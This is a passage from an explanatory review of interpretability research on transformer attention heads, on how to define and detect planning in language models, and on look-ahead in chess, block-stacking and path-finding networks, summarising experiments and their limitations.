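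Ablation is also complicated when a head has several functions, since removing this head to test its part in line breaking would also disturb the handling of years and long words. Other researchers have found heads with several functions too. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) describes automatic labels for the main directions that each head of Llama 3.2 1B responds to, and single heads often received several different interpretations. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mentions successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" but also take part in forming acronyms and in plain copying.

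### A head that selects answers

Kamath and colleagues had earlier traced how Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended. The model correctly chose option B, 1945, over 1776 and 1865. An attention map shows attention from the end of the prompt to option B but doesn't explain why it goes there. In the heads that produced this attention, a "correct answer" feature at option B matched a feature at the end of the prompt that represents being about to answer a multiple-choice question. The query-side bias also matched the "correct answer" feature, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers even without a multiple-choice question.

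To test this account, the researchers weakened the "correct answer" feature at option B and added it to one of the wrong options, which shifted the model's answer. The account explains how the model selected an answer, but the researchers could not trace how it identified 1945 as correct, because error terms obscured the inputs from other positions.

A second case shows why it matters which head a weight belongs to. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that one group of heads attends from the colour word to "banana" when the two match, and another group does so when they don't. An attention map averaged over both groups could look much the same whether the colour is right or wrong.

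In the version with "yellow", the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one, only in the queries of these heads. Attention to "banana" fell in the first group and rose in the second, and the answer changed to "No". Changing the output of even one such head could reverse an answer, though changing "No" to "Yes" took a larger change than changing "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

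Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) contain perhaps the best evidence that a change in attention can account for a change in output. Researchers traced wrong multiple-choice answers to answer-selection heads that no longer reliably attended to the right option. An intervention that restored this attention also restored most of the right answers.

Luger and colleagues then looked at one answer-selection head on ordinary texts. None of the texts where it attended most strongly contained a multiple-choice question, and its attention maps gave only a vague idea of what it did. Plots of its queries, keys and outputs each showed a single cloud without clusters. Feature attributions were more helpful. They showed that in a dialogue, in a piece of code that classified sentiment and in a multiple-choice question, the head attended to something the model had marked as relevant and copied it when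 the model was about to mention it.

The features involved were different in each case, so the head might still have had several separate jobs. Luger and colleagues therefore looked for features that the head's key matrix treats like "correct answer". The closest ones represented other kinds of relevant content, although they had almost nothing in common with "correct answer" in the residual stream. When the researchers had run the same check on the line-width head's year-related behaviour, they had found only features about years. This difference leads them to think that the answer-selection head has one general job, but they are not sure. They looked at only a handful of examples, and "repeats relevant content" is too loose to test, since almost any example could be made to fit it.

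### A country and its own cities

The fourth head attends mostly between names of places, people and teams. In its attention maps, it did not seem to connect things that belong together. In a text about basketball, it attended to Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for. In sentences the researchers then wrote themselves, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did. From "Europe", it attended to Zambia, the only non-European country in a list.

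A systematic test used 185 generated sentences, each of which listed five cities and said that all five were in the same country, when one was elsewhere. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. Picking one of the five cities at random would have given the foreign city about 20% of the time.

The head's query and key matrices produce this pattern. Luger and colleagues computed a query for each country and a key for each city, subtracted the averages, and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. A country's query had an average similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, before the head's matrices transform them, a country and its own cities had a similarity of 0.17. So the head seems to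 lower the scores of a country's own cities rather than raise the score of the foreign one. Because the attention weights add up to 1, the foreign city receives a larger share.

However, this rule did not fit many of the texts in the dataset. In one, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. Because "a" has nothing to do with countries, a reader with only the attention map would probably dismiss the weight as noise or treat "a" as an attention sink.

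Query-key attribution gave a different explanation. The feature pair that contributed most to the score was an Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambian feature in the key. The text was about a trip to Zambia and had earlier mentioned "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. A head in an earlier layer attended from "a" to "chikumbuso" and wrote Zambian features into the residual stream at "a". The later head then matched Ivory Coast against those stored features, rather than against the word "a" itself.

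To test the explanation, the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with other names and measured the weight on "a" again:

| Name in the text | Weight on "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| 51 other African countries (median) | 0.27 |

The low weights for Zambia and Lusaka are consistent with the head giving less weight to pairs that belong together. But a typical other country got 0.27, much less than Ivory Coast, so a mismatch between countries explains only part of the original weight. Removing the Zambian feature at "a" and measuring the weight again would test more directly whether the stored information matters.

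The case is an example of the mixing across layers that Abnar and Zuidema studied. The experiments explain where this head attends, but they do not address whether its output affects what Haiku writes next.

### Features spread over several heads and layers

A head that performs several functions may also share some of them with other heads, which researchers call attention superposition. In a toy example from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a model had to reproduce five simulated attention behaviours with only two heads, and it learned to represent each behaviour as a different mixture of the two. Either head's attention map would then show a blend of several behaviours.

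Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for this in real language models in *Progress on Attention*, a 2025 update from Anthropic. They trained a replacement for an attention layer in an 18-layer transformer. The replacement had 100,000 features, and each moved information between positions using its own weighted combination of the original heads' maps. A second version, in which each feature could use only one head, usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. Its features also attended more often between words that seemed unrelated.

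The same update contains evidence of cross-layer attention representations, which are spread over heads in more than one layer. Jermyn and colleagues trained one dictionary on the values of the heads in layer 4, another on those in layer 10, and a third on both layers together. To reach the same accuracy, the third needed about half as many active features as the other two combined. They chose these layers because the clearest induction heads were there. Such heads may copy much the same information in both layers, so the reduction could be smaller for other pairs of layers. They asked readers to treat all these results as preliminary.

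Outside Anthropic, He and colleagues trained a similar replacement for attention layers, with thousands of small units, and found about 25% of them spread across several original heads. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues split the parameters of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model into simple parts. In the attention layers, these parts typically spanned several heads, even for a behaviour as basic as attending to the previous token.

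Luger and colleagues nevertheless wrote in 2026 that they had no confirmed example, in a real large language model, of a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head and becomes clear only when a few heads are examined together. The evidence from replacement layers does not provide one. One unit that He and colleagues describe predicts a repeated "you" and is split almost equally between two heads of a small model, but each head is recognizable as an induction head on its own.

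Haiku's line-breaking heads do not qualify either, but they show that a reader could understand each head's attention map correctly and still not know what the model had worked out from several heads together. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that attend to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. Each head's weight on that break peaks at a different distance from the end of the line. One head gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left, but the sum of three heads' outputs distinguishes the two cases. The model uses this sum to judge whether the next word still fits.

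### Obstacles to reading a whole attention layer

Researchers can train a replacement for a feed-forward block, made of many simple features, that reproduces much of the block's computation. Luger and colleagues would like a similar replacement for attention, in which each unit would have one job and would often resemble a head. They see four obstacles, including features in superposition and heads that have several jobs.

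The line-width head would be a good test for methods that deal with the first of these. If its three jobs are separate, researchers should be able to build three heads that each do one job and together reproduce the original head's output. Luger and colleagues suggest this experiment as a more direct test than their plots. A head with several jobs need not involve superposition, because its output has many dimensions. It can write information about years in one direction and about line widths in another, and later layers can distinguish the two. A single neuron in a feed-forward block writes in only one direction, so the model needs other neurons to distinguish its meanings.

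Another obstacle is that even a unit with a single job may be too complicated to describe simply. A head with queries and keys of 128 numbers can make up to 128 independent comparisons at once, and the answer-selection head may use many of them. Other cases may be simpler. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) identified small groups of dimensions in the queries and keys of large language models that correspond to categories of meaning, and used them to explain attention scores.

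Several current methods keep their units simple by letting each write in only one direction. Luger and colleagues object that this can split a single behaviour into many units. He and colleagues found separate units for induction with last names, with abbreviations and in Italian. These could all come from one general rule for repeating what came before, in which case a long list of units would make the model look more complicated than it is.

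Researchers still do not know what most heads do, especially those that attend over long distances. They also know little about how heads use competition between positions. A head could follow the rule "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" simply by giving A a higher score. On a text without A, the attention map would show a large weight on B, and query-key attribution would explain why B scored well, but neither would reveal that the head would have attended to A if it had been present. To find that out, researchers would have to add A to the text and see whether the attention moved.

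Four heads are also a very small sample of a model's heads, and Luger and colleagues did not pick them at random. They chose the line-width head partly because its behaviours separated cleanly, and they consider it about as clear an example as they have found. He and colleagues report that an earlier attempt to interpret GPT-2's heads failed for more than 90% of them.

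## What counts as planning in a model that cannot see future words

A causal mask prevents a model from attending to words it hasn't written yet, so people who say an attention map shows the model looking ahead must mean something else. They may mean the weight a token receives from later tokens, the weight on placeholder positions in the input, or the weights of a model without a causal mask. None of these is enough to establish planning, and researchers disagree about what would count as planning.

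### Attention maps that seem to show the future

Suppose a model is given "Because of the rain, Mia" and writes "took an umbrella". It predicts "umbrella" at the position of "an", and the row for "an" in the attention map might have a large weight on "rain". That row exists only once the model has written "an", so a reader who finds the weight in the column for "rain" learns only that the model drew on that position at that point. The weight does not show whether the position held anything about umbrellas, or whether "umbrella" was already settled when the model wrote "took".

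Placeholder positions, such as a row of dots between a question and its answer, hold no content words. An autoregressive model can attend to the dots while it writes the answer because they come before it. A large attention weight on a dot may mean that the model worked something out at that position and later retrieved the result, but the dot may also be an attention sink. Telling which is the case requires replacing the internal state at the dot and checking whether the answer changes.

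BERT has no causal mask, so when it reads a complete sentence, an attention weight from "took" to "umbrella" only means that the model uses one word of a finished text to process another. A masked diffusion model may fill in "took" while the last position still holds a mask token. The weight then goes to whatever earlier layers have computed at that position, which could include a provisional "umbrella". The model could therefore be using a later word before writing it, but the weight alone does not show what the position contains.

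### Definitions of planning, tried on one sentence

Suppose a model has read "Because of the rain, Mia" and is about to continue with "took an umbrella". Definitions of planning differ in what they require of the model's internal state at "Mia".

*Parascopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) uses the least demanding definition. It counts a model as planning at some scale, such as the paragraph, if one can decode information about the coming text at that scale before the model writes it. Under this definition, a model is planning if a probe can read "umbrella" from its state at "Mia".

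Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, set two conditions for planning. In "Mia took an umbrella", a feature at "Mia" must encode "umbrella", which they check by multiplying the feature's direction by the model's final matrix and looking for "umbrella" among the highest-scoring tokens. Subtracting that feature must also change the next token ("took") and at least one token between it and "umbrella" ("an"), and must remove "umbrella" from the output. If a feature for "umbrella" has an effect only just before the word itself, they call this improvisation.

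In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) divide planning into two stages. Forward planning creates a representation of the later word or of a property such as its rhyme. Backward planning uses this representation to generate the words that come before. They call planning successful if the representation helps to cause the later word and the words in between make that word more likely. Here "an" makes "umbrella" more likely because it rules out "raincoat".

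*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses the same two terms more strictly. It counts a representation as forward planning only if that representation causes the model to write the word.

The table shows three possible results of weakening an "umbrella" feature at "Mia", assuming that a probe could read the word there.

| Continuation after the change | Word decodable in advance | State causes the word | State also shapes the words before it |
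|---|---|---|---|
| took an umbrella | yes | no sign of it | no sign of it |
| took an overcoat | yes | yes | no |
| wore a raincoat | yes | yes | yes |

Pochinkov and colleagues would count all three as planning. Hanna and Ameisen would count the second as forward planning, but only the third could meet the conditions of Nainani and colleagues. However, the model would meet all of those conditions if it wrote "stayed at home" after the change, which could simply mean that the intervention had derailed the sentence. Adding the requirement that the original words make the target more likely helps, because it tests whether "took an" suits "umbrella" in particular.

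### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Training scores an autoregressive model only on next-token prediction, so it is not obvious why its state at one position should contain information about later words. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) proposes two explanations. **Pre-caching** is computation the model does to help predict later tokens, even though it doesn't help predict the next one. **Breadcrumbs** are the results of computation that helps predict the next token and also happens to be useful later.

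In the example, the token after "rain" is a comma. If the model computes at "rain" that Mia will need an umbrella, this doesn't help predict the comma, so it is pre-caching. If at "Mia" the model represents the idea of keeping dry, this may help predict "took" and later "umbrella", so it is a breadcrumb. Later positions could attend to "rain" or "Mia" in either case, and the attention map would not show whether the model was pre-caching or leaving a breadcrumb.

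The distinction between pre-caching and breadcrumbs concerns why training produced a computation, which is not quite the same as whether the model plans. A model can pre-cache a fact it may never need without having settled on any later word. A representation of "umbrella" that influences the choice of "took" is useful for the next token, so a plan can also consist of breadcrumbs.

### Training a model only for the next token

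Wu and colleagues measured pre-caching by removing the incentive for it. The error in predicting "umbrella" arises at "an", but a more useful state at "rain" could have reduced it. Ordinary training therefore also adjusts what the model computes at "rain". If *i* is the position of a computation and *j* the position of an error, the update to the model's parameters is

ordinary update = sum over all *i* ≤ *j* of (effect of the computation at *i* on the error at *j*)

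Myopic training keeps only the terms in which *i* and *j* are the same position. The model can still attend to "rain" and use the information there, but training no longer rewards it for storing anything at that position for later use. The myopia gap is the error of the best myopic model minus that of the best ordinary one. If the gap is small, breadcrumbs are nearly sufficient.

They first tried this on an artificial task that makes pre-caching valuable. At each position *n*, the model receives a random number *x* and a switch *z*, which is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0. It has to output

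*y*ₙ = *z*ₙ × [sin(10*x*ₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10*x*ₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − *z*ₙ) × *x*ₙ

The model only has to copy the current number when the switch is off, but it has to add up the sines of the previous ten numbers when the switch is on. A transformer with two layers can do this by computing one sine at each position in its first layer and adding up ten of them in its second. But the sine of the current number doesn't help with the current output, so a myopic model gains nothing from computing it in advance and has to compute all ten sines at once when it needs them.

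The table gives the errors, divided by *p* to make the rows comparable. A model that always output zero would score 1.26.

| Training | *p* = 0.01 | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.3 | *p* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

The ordinary models almost solved the task, and the myopic ones did little better than always answering zero. Linear probes found the sine of the current number in the ordinary models' states after the first layer. A linear probe cannot compute sin(10*x*) from *x*, so the models must have computed it. They did so even when *p* was 0.01 and about 90% of the sines were never needed.

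Ordinary text gave a different result. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens each.

| Model | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Trained only for the next token, using an ordinary model's stored states | 3.26 |
| No information from earlier positions | 5.33 |

Information from earlier positions lowered the error by 2.05 with ordinary training and by 1.93 with myopic training, so about 94% of the benefit was available without pre-caching. The third model could use all its capacity to predict the next token because another model had prepared the earlier states, but it improved by only 0.02. Preparing for later tokens thus seems to reduce ordinary GPT-2's accuracy on the current token very little. But the passages were only 64 tokens long, so the experiment could not have found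 much long-range preparation.

Wu and colleagues compared models from the open Pythia family, ranging from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that the gap grew steadily with size from 70 million upwards. Their 10 million training passages were too few to train the larger models from scratch, so they started from models that had already been trained in the ordinary way. The myopic versions may therefore have kept some pre-caching from that earlier training. Even the largest of these models is also tiny by current standards. The 2024 results are best treated as preliminary evidence that small models rely mostly on breadcrumbs and that pre-caching becomes more important as models grow.

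Wu and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models to multiply numbers of up to five digits, adding zeros to fill each number up to either five or ten digits. With the longer padding, the ordinary model improved, getting 99% of products of two five-digit numbers right, while the myopic model fell from 39% to 5%. Wu and colleagues suggest that ordinary training taught the model to use the extra positions for intermediate work, whereas the zeros only made the relevant digits harder for the myopic model to find.

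### Information about the future that serves the present

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) reports a much larger gap in very small models trained on children's stories, where the error was 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with ordinary training. Pre-caching was barely needed for grammar, since probes recovered parts of speech about equally well from both kinds of model.

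They also point out a third way for a model to acquire information that doesn't help with the next token. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so if it learns to compute something because that helps at some positions, it will also compute it at others where it is useless. A feature with no immediate use may therefore not be preparation for later.

Rofin and colleagues then examined Gemma 2 2B, a trained Google model. They removed features one at a time and compared the effect on the next token with the total effect on later ones. A feature that mainly affects later tokens is a candidate for pre-caching. They also trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five positions further ahead from the model's internal state. These maps relied more on features that served the next token than on the pre-caching features. They take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. The result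 applies only to information that a linear map can extract, but most probes for future words are linear.

### Decoding the next paragraph

Pochinkov and colleagues tried to reconstruct the next paragraph of a text from the internal states of Llama 3.2 3B at the token for the blank line before it. They first inserted the states into a copy of the model with an otherwise empty prompt and had it generate text. They also trained a linear map from the states to a numerical summary of the paragraph, then used another program to turn that summary into text.

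The table compares the results with the paragraph the model had actually written. The similarity scores come from a program that compares the meaning of texts. The last column shows the share of attempts that another language model judged to be at least on a related subject.

| What the reconstruction used | Similarity | Related subject |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | 4% |
| States inserted into an empty prompt | 0.43 | 43% |
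| States read by a linear map | 0.55 | 76% |
| The full earlier text, written again | 0.82 | 99% |

Giving the model only the first five tokens of the paragraph produced a similarity of 0.50, so the states were about as informative as five tokens of the real text. They contained more information about the subject than the details. Only 15% of the attempts with inserted states, and 3% of those with the linear map, shared details with some supporting facts. An attempt to decode an outline of the whole document mostly recovered its general subject.

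The researchers also tested when this information appears, using Gemma 2 9B and 20 pairs of topics. The average similarity to the second topic was 0.12 for text reconstructed from the tokens before the paragraph break, 0.48 at the break, and 0.65 after it. The model seems to assemble information about a paragraph when it is about to start that paragraph, not while it is finishing the previous one.

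Whether this is planning depends on where the information came from. The prompts for the Llama texts already named topics to cover, so some of what the probes found may have been copied from the instructions. Pochinkov and colleagues add that a powerful probe may infer a plan from correlations even if the model has no plan, and that a failed probe does not prove there is no plan. They do not settle how much the model relies on the decoded information.

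### Measuring how far ahead the information reaches

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, object that a probe's score partly depends on what the probe itself can learn. They used mutual information instead, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

*I*(*A*; *B*) = sum over all *a*, *b* of *p*(*a*, *b*) log [*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))]

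If *A* and *B* each take one of two equally common values and always match, their mutual information is log 2, or about 0.69. If they are unrelated, it is 0. A model's internal states are too large for this calculation, so the researchers trained a network to compress them into a limited number of codes. One code summarized the model's states over the given text, or prefix, in every layer except the last. Another summarized the last-layer state from which the model predicted a particular later token. The researchers then got the probabilities by counting how often the codes occurred together.

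They applied this to small models trained on different tasks. In a model that continued sentences from an artificial grammar, the prefix contained most information about the next token, but this fell to about a fifth for the token ten positions later. In a model that found paths between two points in a network, the information stayed high or increased for later tokens. On short paths with two intermediate points, the prefix contained more information about the second point than the first, as one would expect if the model worked backwards from the goal.

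The researchers also mention a simpler explanation. The prompt lists all the connections, and these narrow down which point can come just before the goal. A summary of the prompt would then predict that point fairly well even if the model had not yet chosen a path.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also tested whether models keep track of alternatives. Each network had two correct paths and a decoy. When a model with ordinary next-token training had found one correct path, its prefix contained 7.60 times as much information about the other correct path as about the decoy. On longer paths, the ratio was only 1.45. They use mutual information only to make comparisons within a task, not as a direct measure of planning. Compressing the states discards information, so the absolute amounts mean little.

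### Why a causal effect is stronger evidence

Mutual information avoids some weaknesses of probes, but it does not show what the model uses. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes "encoding evidence", which is about what a state contains, from "causal evidence", which is about what the model uses. Hanna and Ameisen illustrate the difference with a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its later numbers, but that would not show that the model plans them.

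The same problem affects Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*. They had two models generate long lists of guesses at people's heights and used regressions to predict later guesses from earlier internal states. The predictions were less accurate for guesses further ahead but improved as the list grew longer. Eight tokens ahead, the regressions eventually explained nearly 80% of the variation in Llama 3.1 8B's guesses and almost all of it in Qwen 2.5 7B's. Yan and colleagues describe this improvement as increasing adherence to a plan, but repetition could also explain it. The models always chose the most likely token, which can make lists repetitive, and a list that has settled into a pattern is easy to predict without a plan. Each regression was also fitted to only 69 lists, with thousands of numbers per state, so it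 may have overfitted.

It is better evidence if the model's representation of a later word causes it to write that word, but this is still not sufficient to show backward planning. The representation must also shape the words in between. Hanna and Ameisen use the example "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent "Austin" when it processes "Texas", and removing this representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" whichever city came next, so the representation need not have shaped that word.

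Researchers tested whether a word that a model has yet to write can shape the words before it by giving Qwen 3 models texts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" because the word after it is likely to be "accountant". The two smallest models (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters) always chose "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Its features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five where a model had failed made it more likely. Boosting random features did not help.

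To test whether the "accountant" feature raised the score of "an" directly, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the intervention with all other features frozen. The effect was much weaker, so most of the influence seems to pass through other features that promote the right article. Another possible explanation is that the models treat "an accountant" as a single unit. This is less plausible for a different task, in which they had to choose between "there is" and "there are" before writing a number. Smaller models could work out that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog". In these models, the ability to represent a later word developed before the ability to adapt earlier words to it.

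Maar and colleagues found that steering affected the article in all 23 models they tested, which ranged from 1 to 32 billion parameters. When they steered the state at the question mark towards a different answer, for instance from "eye" to "heart", the models wrote "a" more often and "an" less often. This is consistent with the failures of the small Qwen models, since changing how often a model writes each article is easier than getting it to choose the correct one. But in every pair, one noun takes "a" and the other "an", so the steering vector may have contained information about the article as well as the noun. That would make the change in the article weaker evidence of backward planning.

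Whether predicting "an" before "accountant" counts as planning also depends on the definition. Read literally, the conditions of Nainani and colleagues would exclude this case, because they require a change in the next token and in at least one more before the target. Here "an" is the only token between the state that predicts it and "accountant".

Nainani and colleagues applied their own test to 60 short programming tasks that Gemma 2 2B had solved. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and could not classify the rest. In some of the unclear cases, the intervention made the model write nonsense, which could mean either that it had lost a plan or that the change was too strong. One of the clearer examples was a program that builds the largest possible number from a list of digits. Just before the model wrote "digits", a feature for "sort" was active. When the researchers suppressed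 it, the model began with "max" instead, never sorted the list and produced a program that failed.

Another of their examples is much less convincing. The model wrote a formula for tetrahedral numbers that contains "n+2", and the test traced a plan for the "2" back to the word "find" in the instructions. That word seems to come before any mention of tetrahedral numbers, and the causal mask prevents later words from affecting the model's state at "find". The feature there therefore could not have contained a plan for this formula, even though suppressing it changed the program.

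## Attention in chess, block-stacking and path-finding networks

Researchers who study chess puzzles, block stacking or path finding know the correct plan in advance, so they can check an attention map against it. The input also contains the parts of the plan. A chess network has an input position for every square a piece might later move to, and a path-finding prompt lists every point the path could pass through. These networks can therefore attend directly to a future step, even if they have a causal mask. Such attention may not affect the output, and the studies differ a lot in how well they tested whether it does.

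### Future moves in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The engine normally combines a network with a program that searches through possible moves, but they used only the network, which takes a board and computes a probability for every legal move in one forward pass. It is a transformer with 15 layers of 24 attention heads each. Each of the 64 squares is a position in the input sequence, and there is no causal mask, so every head has a map of 64 × 64 weights.

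In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. Leela chooses only the first move from the starting board. It chooses the follow-up in a later forward pass, on the new board. The experiments therefore tested whether information about the follow-up (rook to h4) influences the choice of the first move (knight to g6).

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from the website Lichess, each with a single winning line. They kept those in which Leela gave every move by the player a probability of at least 50%, while a much smaller network gave each of those moves at most 10%. The small network also had to find the opponent's reply easily, since otherwise nobody could predict the follow-up. About 22,500 puzzles remained. The results therefore apply to positions where look-ahead is especially likely, not to Leela's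 play in general.

Their first evidence came from activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a slightly different board on which the winning move no longer worked, for instance by adding a pawn. They chose changes that strongly affected Leela but hardly affected the small network, to target computations that only Leela performs. They then copied the internal state of one square from the changed board into the run on the original board. In layer 10, patching the follow-up's landing square (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the first move's landing square and the square they had changed, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

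In later layers, the first move's landing square (g6) mattered most, so some head probably copies information from h4 to g6. The best candidate was head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12). Patching it alone had by far the largest average effect of any single head. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of the 4,096 weights in its attention map was from the first move's landing square to the follow-up's landing square.

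That observation comes only from the attention map, so Jenner and colleagues tested it by setting just this weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. As a control, they set the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together, which had a much smaller effect. One of about 1.5 million attention weights can therefore be decisive, though the effect was smaller in most puzzles, where Leela may use other routes.

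By looking at attention maps, they also identified heads whose maps resemble the legal moves of one type of piece: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. Such a head might help the network compute what a rook could do once it reached h4. To check this, they blocked attention to the follow-up move's landing square in the heads for the piece that would move there, but left the link for the follow-up move itself intact. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or attention to a random square, had little effect. The intervention showed that the labels taken from the maps were useful.

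The last piece of evidence is a probe trained to predict the follow-up move. Like an attention score, it compares the state at the first landing square with the states at all other squares. After layer 12, it was 92% accurate, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of Leela with random parameters. The patching and ablation results indicate that Leela also uses this information.

Together, these results are strong evidence that Leela looks ahead in the selected puzzles, but they do not show how it does so. Leela adds a term computed from the whole board to its attention scores, and Jenner and colleagues did not study why L12H12 attends where it does.

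### Other puzzles and wrong answers

The selection raised the share of puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move from 47% to 83%. This usually happens because the player sacrifices a piece there. The effects were weaker in the selected puzzles where the reply lands elsewhere. In those puzzles, the control result for L12H12 was also reversed, as removing the 4,095 other weights had a larger effect than removing the link to the follow-up.

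Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted puzzles by which moves share a landing square. Head L12H12 was important mainly when the opponent captured on the first move's landing square and the third move went to a different square, especially if the line ended in checkmate. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head had a strong effect. L12H12's attention map alone would therefore give a good account of only one kind of puzzle.

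Cruz also found weak signs that Leela represents moves further ahead, up to the player's fourth move. In 609 puzzles with two roughly equal lines of play, replacing Leela's internal state at the square of one line's follow-up move often made it more likely to choose the other line. This suggests that the network compares alternatives, a possibility Jenner and colleagues had not tested. But Cruz could not determine whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching, and attention heads that specialize in particular patterns are compatible with both.

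In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) repeated the experiments on puzzles that Leela gets wrong. For each layer, they computed which move Leela would choose if it stopped there. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the correct move ranked first in some intermediate layer but not in the final output.

The evidence for look-ahead was similar in these puzzles. The probe found the follow-up with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles Leela solved. Removing the single link in L12H12 again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases. An analyst could therefore read the attention map correctly, confirm the reading with an ablation and still predict the wrong move.

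In 63.4% of these puzzles, the network still ranked the correct move first after the last attention block. The final feed-forward block then put another move first, so no attention map shows this change. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that training had biased the network toward safe moves, because most of the correct solutions involved a sacrifice. Steering the network to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats recovered the correct move in 71.7% of the puzzles, which supports their explanation.

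### Stacking blocks with a language model

In *Unlocking the Future*, Men, Cao and colleagues (2024) searched for look-ahead in two language models, Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B. They used Blocksworld, a planning task that involves moving coloured blocks between piles, one at a time, to reach a given arrangement. The prompt describes the starting piles, the goal and the steps so far, and the model fills in the next colour, for instance after "pick-up". After they fine-tuned both models on 567 optimal plans, the models got 61% and 63% of the longest plans entirely right. The researchers analysed 400 correct examples.

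Men and colleagues multiplied each attention weight by its gradient to find out where the last position draws its information from. The gradient estimates how much a slight change in the weight would affect the prediction error. The description of the goal scored high at all six steps, and recent steps scored higher than older ones. These scores are more informative than the weights alone, but they do not distinguish look-ahead from greedy choice, because a model that considered only its next move would also need to know the goal.

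Their evidence for look-ahead comes mainly from probes. A linear probe on Llama's internal states at step 1 predicted the colour needed at step 6 with 51% accuracy, and accuracy was higher for nearer steps. However, 51% is the best result from several probes, and the test set had only about 80 examples. The prompt also contains the starting piles and the goal, which together determine the plan, so a probe might itself compute part of the answer from the model's representation of the piles. Repeating the test on an untrained network, as Jenner and colleagues did, would help show how much the probes themselves contribute.

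Men and colleagues also intervened on attention by setting the keys of all colours in the earlier steps to zero in every layer, then restoring one step at a time. Restoring step 2 alone raised Vicuna's probability for the right colour at step 6 by 0.24. They take this as causal proof that the model is not greedy.

The conclusion does not follow, because the experiment shows only that later choices depend on earlier steps. Step 2 was already in the text when the model predicted step 6, and even a greedy model has to track which blocks have moved. Look-ahead requires earlier choices to depend on something about later ones, which one could test by changing the representation of step 6 at step 1 and checking whether the model then picks a different first block.

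The intervention also doesn't fully block attention to a position. Setting the key to zero makes the position's score 0, but its weight stays above 0 and can even increase if the score was negative before.

### Tracing a path back from the goal

*Interpreting Planning in Transformers* (Sheshadri, Levoso and colleagues, 2023), a report from a short research competition, describes small autoregressive transformers trained to find paths. The prompt lists the connections (edges) between 16 numbered points (nodes), then the goal and the start. The model then outputs the path node by node. The main example is a model with six layers and one attention head per layer. It works on trees, where only one path leads from the start to the goal.

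Suppose the goal is node 4 and the path ends 3 → 0 → 4. In the first layer, the positions where the model writes the path attend to the goal. In the second layer, they attend to the edge 0 → 4, and in the third, to the edge 3 → 0. The attention maps of these three layers therefore trace the path backwards from the goal. From the fourth layer on, the pattern becomes harder to follow.

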